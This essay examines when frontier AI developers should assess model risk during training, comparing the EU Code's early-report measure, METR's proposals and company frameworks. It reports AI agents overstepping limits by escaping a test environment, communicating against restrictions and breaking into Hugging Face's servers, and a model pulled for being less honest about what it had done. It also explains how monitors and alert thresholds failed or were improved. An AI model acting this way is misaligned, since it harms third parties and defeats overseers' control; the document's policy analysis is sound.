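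### Whether an early verdict would mislead

Microsoft's objection that an early assessment would be misleading is more serious than the objection that it would be incomplete, because an official can allow for missing information more easily than for a wrong impression.

Suppose that on day 42 a checkpoint correctly answers 20% of a set of questions about dangerous biology, and the developer reports that it has found no worrying capability. An official with several other models to follow sets the report aside. On day 60, a later checkpoint answers 50% correctly. On the strictest reading of METR's conditions for an update, the reassuring report remains the latest one for at least twelve weeks. Without that report, the official would have known only that a very large model was coming, and might have asked more questions.

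A company may also forecast a dangerous capability that its model never develops, and face pressure to restrict the model because of the forecast. If managers expect this, they have a reason to keep their forecasts vague or not make any, and the company would then lose information it could use for its own planning.

Most of this damage is avoidable. The developer could present the 20% as a minimum, add its forecast for the finished model, and name the result that would change its mind. An official who read this would be better placed than one who had only the notification. Requiring an update as soon as a significant danger appeared, without a twelve-week gap, and dropping the name "adequacy assessment" would also help. Microsoft's objection is therefore strong against Measure II.9.2 on the strictest reading of its update rule, but much weaker against early reports in general. Even a carefully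 worded report could lead officials or managers to hold on to their first impression for too long.

Microsoft's wording also doesn't quite fit the measure, which concerned systemic risk. Microsoft warned of a misleading picture of "model reliability", but a model can be both highly reliable and very dangerous.

### Trade secrets and the limits of the Act

Developers complained throughout the drafting that the Code would expose their secrets, but they were mostly objecting to duties other than the early report. Microsoft objected to documenting details of a model's architecture, exact amounts of training data and methods for making synthetic data. Google objected to giving precise parameter counts and describing training infrastructure. In the joint paper, the companies called deep access for outside evaluators a red line. By July 2025, the Code no longer included the early report. Google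 still had concerns about trade secrets and slow approvals when it announced that month that it would sign the final version, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025).

Brundage applied the secrecy argument to forecasts, which were central to the early report. He pointed out that the EU hadn't shown it could protect them from theft, and feared that a poorly guarded collection would help attackers decide which company to hack and what to look for. He also doubted that policymakers needed the forecasts, since there was already plenty of public evidence that AI was advancing very quickly. Until the EU had secure facilities and vetted staff, he would generally have asked companies for information about their models' capabilities, goals, risk evaluations and safeguards, but not for forecasts.

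He said this was one of the recommendations he was least sure of, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Public evidence shows that the field is moving fast, but officials can't tell from it which company's next model may cross a threshold, or when. Better security at the AI Office would also address his main concern without delaying the assessment. Waiting does, however, reduce what a thief can gain, because a forecast about a model is worth less once competitors can buy access to the model.

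Some critics also argued that the draft went beyond the Act. Microsoft made this argument against mandatory outside assessment, reports on near-misses and several documentation duties, but not against Measure II.9.2. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Code could only clarify obligations already in the Act, because the Commission would approve it through an implementing act, which may not amend or supplement the underlying law. His examples of overreach were outside evaluators and copyright. The trade association eco also wanted any additions to go through a legislative procedure.

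One could extend Ebers's reasoning to the early report, which the Act doesn't mention. A defender would answer that a code is meant to specify how and when to show compliance. Who is right depends on whether the duty to assess development risks applies before release, which neither Ebers nor eco addresses.

### How much support waiting has

Many industry groups criticised the third draft, but mostly in general terms. The day after it appeared, Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* that the technology sector was still worried. Twelve digital associations called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step and found its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation BDI warned of costly reporting, especially for industrial users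 of AI, in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

These statements show that companies disliked the amount of reporting, but they are poor evidence that companies agreed with Microsoft's specific point that a report during training came too soon. The statements are also not all independent of one another, since Microsoft's register entry lists eco among its 50 memberships.

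There is less support for waiting among people without a commercial stake. Ebers's objections would apply to a new duty at any stage of a model's life. Brundage comes closer to supporting a wait, since withholding forecasts would have removed much of what an early report could contain, but he didn't propose that regulators wait for the finished model. He worried that inefficient paperwork would give safety work a bad name inside companies, and suggested replacing some of it with visits by outside assessors, who would join a company for a week every few months, with deep access, and tell the EU whether it was complying. If a visit took place during a training run, the assessors could inspect the checkpoint, the security and the test plans themselves, and the developer's specialists would have much less to write.

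## The case for a report while the model is still being developed

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), published about two months before the EU's third draft, METR argued that a great deal can go wrong before a model is finished. This would weaken the case for waiting until then to assess its risks. Testing cars and toys just before they are sold works because the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while only its developer has access to it. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them.

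METR still wanted companies to test models before release. It thought these tests were probably necessary and would prevent many harms, but that companies were neglecting the rest of development. Other arguments for an early report are that safeguards take time to build, that it is hard for a company to cancel a model it has already paid for, and that regulators need time to prepare.

### Harm before release

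Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or identity checks, so testing those safeguards before launch does little to reduce the risks from theft. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use. If a company takes a model off the market or tells its staff to stop using it, the risks from that use end. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if the company never trains the model again.

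Employees could also misuse a model that outsiders have never heard of, and an agent might pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR gave the examples of an agent sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company, or persuading people to help it, and thought such behaviour could begin during training.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, expects the most advanced models to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. A company can use such a model to do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and so build the next model faster. Competitors and regulators cannot see what the company has. If Apollo is right, the final Code's dependence on release is a serious weakness.

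OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a milder case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A limited group of staff had begun using a model trained for long tasks, and they saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended their access, then built new tests and better monitoring before restoring limited use. This supports METR's claim that internal use is risky, but OpenAI learned about the failures only because staff were using the model, so a report written before that use began would have missed them too.

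METR asked companies to forecast capabilities, to test for dangerous ones at least before widespread internal use, and to avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle. It also wanted them to publish how they decide whether to train a larger model. It did not ask for a document on each model by a fixed date, and it warned that disclosure can weaken security, since secrecy gives a model some protection. METR therefore gives a strong reason for somebody to assess a model early, but its argument alone doesn't show that the developer should send the results to a regulator.

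### Safeguards that take months

If tests just before launch show that a model is dangerous, the developer may have time to add a filter, but probably not to rebuild the computer network where it trains and stores its models. METR therefore wanted companies to secure their weights before developing more powerful models.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how long this work takes. On 19 July, the company discovered that its agents had broken out of a test environment. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards urgently needed strengthening at every stage of training. It was also worried about Astra, its next flagship model, which showed early signs of reaching "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework.

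OpenAI had by then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.) According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs couldn't restart until staff had moved them to upgraded environments. The company estimated that its new monitoring would add 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff were still finding gaps in September, so the work took at least one month and more likely two or more.

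In the example timetable above, work that began with the early report on day 42 would have had 168 days before release, enough for a project of this size, while work that began with the final tests might have had two or three weeks.

A developer can act on its own forecast without sending it to anyone, so an external report gains time only if the developer would otherwise have made no forecast or put off the work. Microsoft would rely on the developer's own framework to prompt the forecast and the work, but by the time a test shows a significant risk, it may be too late to start on the safeguards that take longest to put in place.

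### When the money has been spent

CSET worries that a company will relax its risk limits as a launch approaches, and even perfectly rational managers would have a financial reason to do so.

Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and that the company expects it to bring in $3 billion in revenue. (These numbers are invented.) The company gives up $2 billion of expected profit if it cancels the project before training, but $3 billion if it cancels the finished model, because it can't recover the training cost. A company that weighs the cost of stopping against the harm it expects will therefore need stronger evidence of harm to cancel a finished model. Managers who feel committed to a project because of what they have spent will need even stronger evidence.

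By day 42, the company would have spent $350 million. Cancelling then would save the remaining $650 million but cost the company $2.35 billion overall. So the early report would have come after about a third of the damage to the company's incentives had been done. On this argument, the best time for a report is before training starts, but the third draft would have required one by then only from developers that settled their plans well in advance.

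Competition also makes it harder for a developer to stop. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and has since cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common safety standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

A company can still cancel a finished model. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission.

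But OpenAI gave up unusually little by stopping in this case. The predecessor was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as fairly normal, since the model would not have been good for users. A company would find it much harder to withhold a model that its customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

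### What a regulator could do with the time

An official who first hears about a model's capabilities on launch day can't do much to prepare for them. With five months' warning, the official could find specialists to examine the developer's test plan, or urge hospitals and power companies to fix their software before a model that is good at finding flaws becomes widely available.

METR makes a similar point about the public. Some developers have versions of their image generators that lack the usual restrictions and can make extremely realistic pictures of almost anything. People who know this can be suspicious of a shocking photograph, but people who don't may believe it. METR also thinks that a company that imposes a risk on people owes them an explanation of its precautions, even if they can't act on it.

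Apollo considers a longer timescale and argues that governments are running out of time to set rules for internal deployment, because companies have strong reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. Some people inside the companies seem to agree that officials know too little. Mowshowitz describes a September 2026 paper, written by a group that includes senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, that asks the government to quickly gain insight into the automation of AI research.

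Whether an early report would have met this need would have depended on who read it. If each of the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters had in mind trained three new models a year, the AI Office would receive 15 to 45 early reports. A specialist who spent a week on each could just about read them all, but would have little time to ask questions or check answers. The reports would also need to be more specific than "we may reach our next risk tier this year", or the Office would learn little more from them than it does from a notification.

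### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, also took part. The research model had gone through reinforcement learning that began in May and June. Staff were measuring how well it could hack and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect its full ability.

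The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training, against restrictions | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July outage didn't know how serious it was |
| 27 June | Explored the research network during a test | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
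| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service after taking control of it | Staff repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | No detection |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation; OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on another service. METR (2026) investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect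 its customers' data. The company quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs.

#### Would an early report have helped?

OpenAI might not have had to write such a report. Measure II.9.2 depended on a notification, and it is unclear whether a company must notify the Commission of a research model that it will never sell. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles systemic risk under EU and Californian law, applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. The July agents did get around oversight, but a model being tested may not count as "deployed".

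If OpenAI had written a report, its forecasts probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in. The company was testing the model because it already suspected that the model might be good at hacking. The problem was that the agents got out of the test environment through flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI had checked the environment and believed it was secure, and would presumably have told the AI Office so.

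The test also contributed to the incident. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. A report on the model's capabilities would probably not have covered the design of one test.

The early report's part on risks during development might have been more useful. OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. An engineer who had to write down that the company was testing a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards and without this monitoring might have seen the problem, or an official might have asked about it.

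According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident closely before the replay, so the system may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before.

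OpenAI also found, looking back, that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Behavioural tests on successive checkpoints could have caught this trend, but a single document written six weeks into pre-training could not have, because reinforcement learning hadn't started by then.

The incident also weakens the case for waiting until a model is finished. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. An assessment of the finished product would therefore have found very little of the behaviour that caused the damage.

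### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's September training run

In July 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that it had misconfigured some of its evaluations. An early report would have been even less likely to prevent this, because it would have described the test plan in general terms, and someone can enter the wrong settings even when the plan is sound. A standing rule that a second engineer must check the settings of every test would have been more likely to prevent the mistake.

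OpenAI's next failure happened during training. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get past network filtering and gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later disclosure. The model queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

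In the summer, nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of agents on the internet and the investigation that uncovered the attack, while in September a person started looking after 18 minutes. The response was faster because of monitoring that ran regardless of any forecast about the model. But two months of security work had still left gaps, and an early report that described the network as isolated would have been wrong.

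These incidents confirm that a model can cause harm before release, and outside its developer's own systems. They are much weaker evidence for the specific remedy in the third draft, because each failure was in the environment around the model.

### A safety case for the training run

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, proposes a more demanding approach than an early report. The company wants to document the risks of its training runs, ideally in full safety cases. It calls these an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and don't cover internal or external deployment.

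The evidence would cover three areas. For alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, staff would check the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and make sure the scoring penalises cheating. They would track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which the training run can't proceed. The automated graders wouldn't see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there.

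OpenAI would test containment by using checkpoints from its most advanced runs to attack its own test environments and any service the model could reach, after analysing whether this was safe. It would monitor runs live for misbehaviour, alert someone on call, and automatically pause a run before the model does harm. It would store records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

The people who run the training would also have to record dissenting views and imagine in advance how the run might fail. In Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run. The company would keep the ability to pause the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. It would also investigate the causes of any incident and publish its findings. Mowshowitz would add the board and some technical staff to the people who can block the run.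 He doubts that these measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

#### How METR's version differs

The "pre-scaleup safety case" in METR's 2025 template also comes before the developer commits itself. But it uses scaling laws and earlier tests to forecast how far the developer can safely scale, so its argument fails if the trend does not continue.

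OpenAI's version relies less on prediction, because staff can check today whether the monitor catches planted examples of misbehaviour and whether a strong checkpoint can escape its environment. This version would probably have been more useful before the July incident, because the research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol and an argument based on scale alone might have given little cause for alarm. But the break-in happened during a test of the model, so guidelines for training runs wouldn't have been enough on their own.

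METR's version is better suited to assessing the risk of theft, since a company needs to know how valuable the weights will be before it decides how well to guard them. It also comes early enough to influence how large a model the company trains. A developer could reasonably write METR's version before pre-training and OpenAI's before reinforcement learning.

A safety case written during training stretches the usual meaning of the term. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come to the subject from safety engineering and law, tie a safety case to the deployment of a system in a given context. The context is easier to describe during training, because the model should stay on the developer's own computers. But the model changes every day, so an argument that was sound for one checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

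### What has followed since October

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that it slows releases when it needs more time to meet its standards.

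The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That is more scrutiny than approval by three executives, but the reviewers all belong to OpenAI or the foundation. A regulator would still have to ask for the safety case, or wait until the company published something about it.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build systems beyond agreed capability thresholds. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. The proposal is much stricter than Measure II.9.2, which would have let a company report that its safeguards weren't ready and carry on training.

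OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce its thresholds and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity during pre-training, which would allow an early decision. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

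Other developers are taking similar steps. Anthropic has delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development a few hours before OpenAI's post. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. The body could provide some of the outside scrutiny that OpenAI's process lacks if it can examine safety cases before training runs begin, but each company will still judge its own case if the body only writes standards.

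### Standing precautions in place of a document

Critics of early reports can instead argue from the events of 2026 that a developer could apply the same precautions to every training run, whatever it expects of the model, instead of writing a report on each model. The September monitoring worked this way, so it didn't depend on a correct forecast, and it covered a research model that an EU report might never have mentioned.

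OpenAI has adopted several such rules. It now monitors the reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol in all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. If an alert suggests a severe breach, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to IT之家, OpenAI can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use, which is close to the minimum METR asked for in 2025.

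For accidents like those of 2026, standing precautions are a better remedy than a report. They act within minutes, while an official might take weeks to read a report and reply. They also protect against errors that nobody thought to list. But most of them depend on someone judging how capable a particular model is. OpenAI's monitoring rule starts at a stated level of capability, and the company extended it to all of Astra's work with tools only after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

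A rule that applies only above a high capability threshold can miss a model that causes harm below it. Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company doesn't plan to deploy it. But OpenAI raised the possibility of Critical capability in connection with Astra, separately from the July attack on Hugging Face, so the requirement may not have covered the model that led the attack.

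Outsiders also can't tell whether a company follows its rules. Before July, OpenAI could truthfully have told a regulator that it monitored many of its frontier training runs, and the regulator would have had no particular reason to ask about tests. A short notice at the start of each major run could fix this. In it, the developer would confirm which standing precautions apply, list every exception and the reason for it, and say which safeguards it still has to build. Most of this information exists before the first checkpoint, so Microsoft's objection that there is nothing yet to report would be weak here.

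## The case for repeated assessment in place of a single deadline

Officials who receive a short notice at the start of a training run learn which precautions the developer has taken, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Supporters of repeated assessment want the developer to test the model many times, before and after release. Most of these tests would be quick and automated, but the developer would assess the model thoroughly before making its biggest decisions.

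This makes each assessment easier, because it has to hold only until the next one. In the worked example, the early report of day 42 might have had to hold for twelve weeks or more, while the model went through most of its pre-training. Under METR's April 2025 template, the developer asks a narrower question at each milestone: could the model foreseeably reach a higher risk tier before the next one? If so, the developer puts suitable safeguards in place before the model reaches that tier, and pauses development if it needs time for more tests. It also records the date, the stage of development, the results and its decision.

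The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also lean toward repeated assessment. In a passage that METR quotes, the Commission says that developers must assess and mitigate systemic risk "continuously", and that they may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The hard part is choosing what should prompt each assessment. METR lists milestones based on training compute, changes of stage or access, and test scores. Developers can also schedule assessments by date.

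### Counting training compute

The simplest rule is to assess the model each time its training compute has grown by a fixed factor. Developers already track compute because it is expensive, and models have generally become more capable as compute has grown. METR suggests a factor of two. Anthropic previously used a factor of four, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

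Suppose a training run grows from 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, to 5 × 10^26, a 50-fold increase. One assessment per doubling of compute gives five assessments, because five doublings multiply compute by 32 and six by 64. One per quadrupling gives two, because two quadruplings multiply it by 16 and three by 64. In general, the number of assessments is log(total growth) / log(growth between assessments), which is 5.6 and 2.8 here, rounded down.

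The table shows when the assessments would happen if the whole run took 120 days at a steady rate.

| Training compute reached | Day | One per doubling | One per quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 5 | Assess | – |
| 4 × 10^25 | 10 | Assess | Assess |
| 8 × 10^25 | 19 | Assess | – |
| 1.6 × 10^26 | 38 | Assess | Assess |
| 3.2 × 10^26 | 77 | Assess | – |
| 5 × 10^26 (end of run) | 120 | – | – |

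Under the doubling rule, the developer assesses the model three times in the first 19 days and not at all in the last 43. Under the quadrupling rule, the developer goes 82 days without an assessment and does 68% of the training in that time. Neither rule requires the developer to test the model at the end of pre-training. The early milestones are also too close together for thorough assessments. If a full assessment took three weeks, two more would come due before the developer had finished the first.

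Bunching tests early in the run makes some sense, because performance tends to follow the ratio by which compute has grown. The model may improve as much between days 5 and 10 as between days 38 and 77. But the later improvement is likely to matter more, because the model is closer to being dangerous by then. A developer could keep the same spacing but count doublings back from the planned end of the run, as in the earlier timetable. It would then test the model at the end of pre-training, but would have to recalculate the test dates if it extended the run.

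METR's rule uses effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as the number of operations. In an example from Anthropic, a company trains with three times as many operations and methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. That is three full doublings, while counting operations alone gives one. Effective compute is a better measure of progress, but the developer has to estimate the efficiency gain, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

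Anthropic's first policy also set a safety margin in compute, with a sixfold buffer between a model that triggers a warning and one that is dangerous. With a test at every fourfold increase, a model that only just avoided the warning at one test would, at the next, still need 1.5 times as much compute to become dangerous. The buffer works only if the company knows how much more compute would make a model dangerous. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for such precise predictions.

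#### After pre-training

Compute is a much poorer guide once pre-training ends. In the example, the developer made its last assessment at 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so the next one is due at 6.4 × 10^26. If it now adds a stage of reinforcement learning that uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training, the total rises only to 5.5 × 10^26. No assessment is due, even though the model may have learned to work for hours as an agent. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training, the developer would have to make one assessment, a little over a quarter of the way through the stage, and none after that.

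New tools and wider access add no training compute, but a model that could only write text becomes riskier when its developer connects it to the internet, and riskier again when thousands of employees start to rely on it. More computing power per answer can also make a model more capable without further training. A rule based only on scale might also have missed the research model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

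### Changes of stage and access

METR's menu has six milestones for stages and access. The developer could assess the model:

- after pre-training;
- before and after each round of fine-tuning;
- before reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training;
- before new internal teams get access;
- before the model gets network access, tools or other new abilities;
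- before the model runs significant internal operations.

It matters whether the test comes before or after the change. A test after fine-tuning can show that the model has become more dangerous, but by then the weights exist and somebody could steal them. A developer that tests the model before connecting it to a network can still decide against the connection.

METR recommends assessing a model each time compute doubles and before significant internal operations. This is sensible for a company worried that a model might sabotage its research, but it leaves a large gap. In the example, the developer could finish pre-training after day 77, do a modest amount of reinforcement learning and connect the model to the internet for testing, all without reaching another milestone. METR's November 2025 revision lists more points for light tests, including at the end of each post-training phase and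 before the model gets new tools. But it joins the items with "and/or", so a company could still adopt only some of them.

Stage milestones also have weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can continue for months, so a developer that tests only at the end of that stage may find a problem long after it began. If a developer trains and updates its models almost continuously, its staff have to decide where one stage ends and the next begins. They also have to decide which internal operations are "significant", when colleagues may be keen to start using the model.

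A more basic problem is that these milestones cover only access that the developer grants. A rule requiring an assessment before network access wouldn't have covered OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because no one had decided to connect them to the internet. Only live monitoring could have caught the breach when it happened.

### Test scores and dates

A developer can also start a full assessment when the model scores above a set limit. This is the most direct approach because it depends on what the model can do, whether the model improved through more compute, better data or a new tool.

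Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines score limits with scheduled full assessments. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards, and sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. The less often the company does full assessments, the lower it has to set the alert thresholds. It may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up.

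If the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, its response plan may include raising the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious. But a company that raises the threshold each time a model reaches it will eventually get no warning before a model reaches the critical level.

Score limits work only if something else prompts developers to run the tests. METR suggests running automated benchmarks after each significant training phase, with an alert for unexpected jumps. Developers can still miss an ability that no test covers or that their testers fail to draw out. METR also cautions that there is no clear way to translate scores on the cyber and biology benchmarks it lists into an ability to cause real-world harm.

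When assessments follow a calendar, outsiders can see whether a report is late without knowing anything about the company's training runs. Regular assessments also catch gradual changes that were each too small to set off an alert. But the dates are not tied to what is happening to the model. With six months between assessments, a developer could start and finish a 120-day pre-training run without assessing the model once.

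Shorter intervals can leave less time to improve the evaluations, as Anthropic found. Its first policy called for evaluations at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished a round three days late, and says the delay gave staff time to improve their elicitation. In October 2024, it changed the rule to call for evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

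Anthropic's account is useful evidence because the company tried a three-month schedule. But it was also explaining why it had missed its own deadline, so it had a reason to present the deadline as unhelpful. Its experience is a good argument against full assessments every three months, but a much weaker one against automated tests, which a company can run overnight with little extra work from the people who design its biological or cyber evaluations.

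### How three leading companies do it

In 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve company policies it compared addressed how often to evaluate models. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia were the exceptions. The table compares three of the other nine companies.

| Company | What starts an assessment | What outsiders receive | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or risky | Public Risk Reports, with redactions | Development and deployment, but only in certain competitive situations |
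| OpenAI | A planned deployment, with optional light tests and a six-monthly decision on updating the Model Report | System cards or similar reports at launch | Release and, since November 2026, internal use; also development at "Critical" capability |
| Google DeepMind | The first external deployment, then significant changes in capability | Information for governments if a model at a critical level poses a serious unmitigated risk | External and high-risk internal deployment; further development waits only for adequate security |

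Signatories of the EU Code owe the AI Office their Model Reports as well.

#### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy around a weaker commitment to produce regular Risk Reports, in which it assesses the risks of its models together and explains why it considers those risks justified.

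The reports cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. They also cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. This includes at least any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reports don't have to cover a model still in training that staff aren't using yet, so Anthropic's schedule is a weaker substitute for an early report than it may appear.

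Anthropic also publishes an analysis outside the normal schedule when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

Anthropic still commits to delay, but only for models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If it has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay such a model if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

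Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The argument is serious, especially if the company's rivals are only weeks behind. But it also means that Anthropic can describe a danger in a Risk Report without having to stop. The separate safety goals that Anthropic publishes don't require it to stop either, since it calls them "no hard commitments", as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out.

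#### OpenAI's optional triggers

The EU Code requires light tests at trigger points during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is less strict about them. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run such tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. It doesn't specify a compute interval or a stage of training at which it would run them.

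Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. These exceptions avoid needless updates, but the one for an upcoming release could leave an old report in place longer than planned if the company postponed the release.

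OpenAI's practice is now stricter than this document suggests. Its *Preparedness Framework* also covers development at Critical capability, and the company added reviews and monitoring after the summer of 2026. A company can tighten its rules this quickly after problems occur, but it can also loosen them without outside approval.

#### Google DeepMind's comparison with the last full assessment

Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally, with a possible exception for low-risk deployments such as those to a few trusted testers. After each later post-training run, it checks whether the model's capabilities have changed enough to require another full assessment.

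It compares the new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. This helps staff notice small gains that add up over several updates. Suppose five updates each raise a model's score on a cyber test by four points. Staff who compared each version only with the previous one might dismiss every change as minor, but comparing the fifth version with the one they fully assessed would show a 20-point rise.

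Development rarely has to wait for safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind can continue training a model that has reached a critical level for biological or cyber misuse before those safeguards are ready, provided that it considers the model's security adequate. One way to meet that condition is to match the security of other models with similar capabilities. If every company uses that standard, they could all judge their security adequate even if none of them could stop a capable thief.

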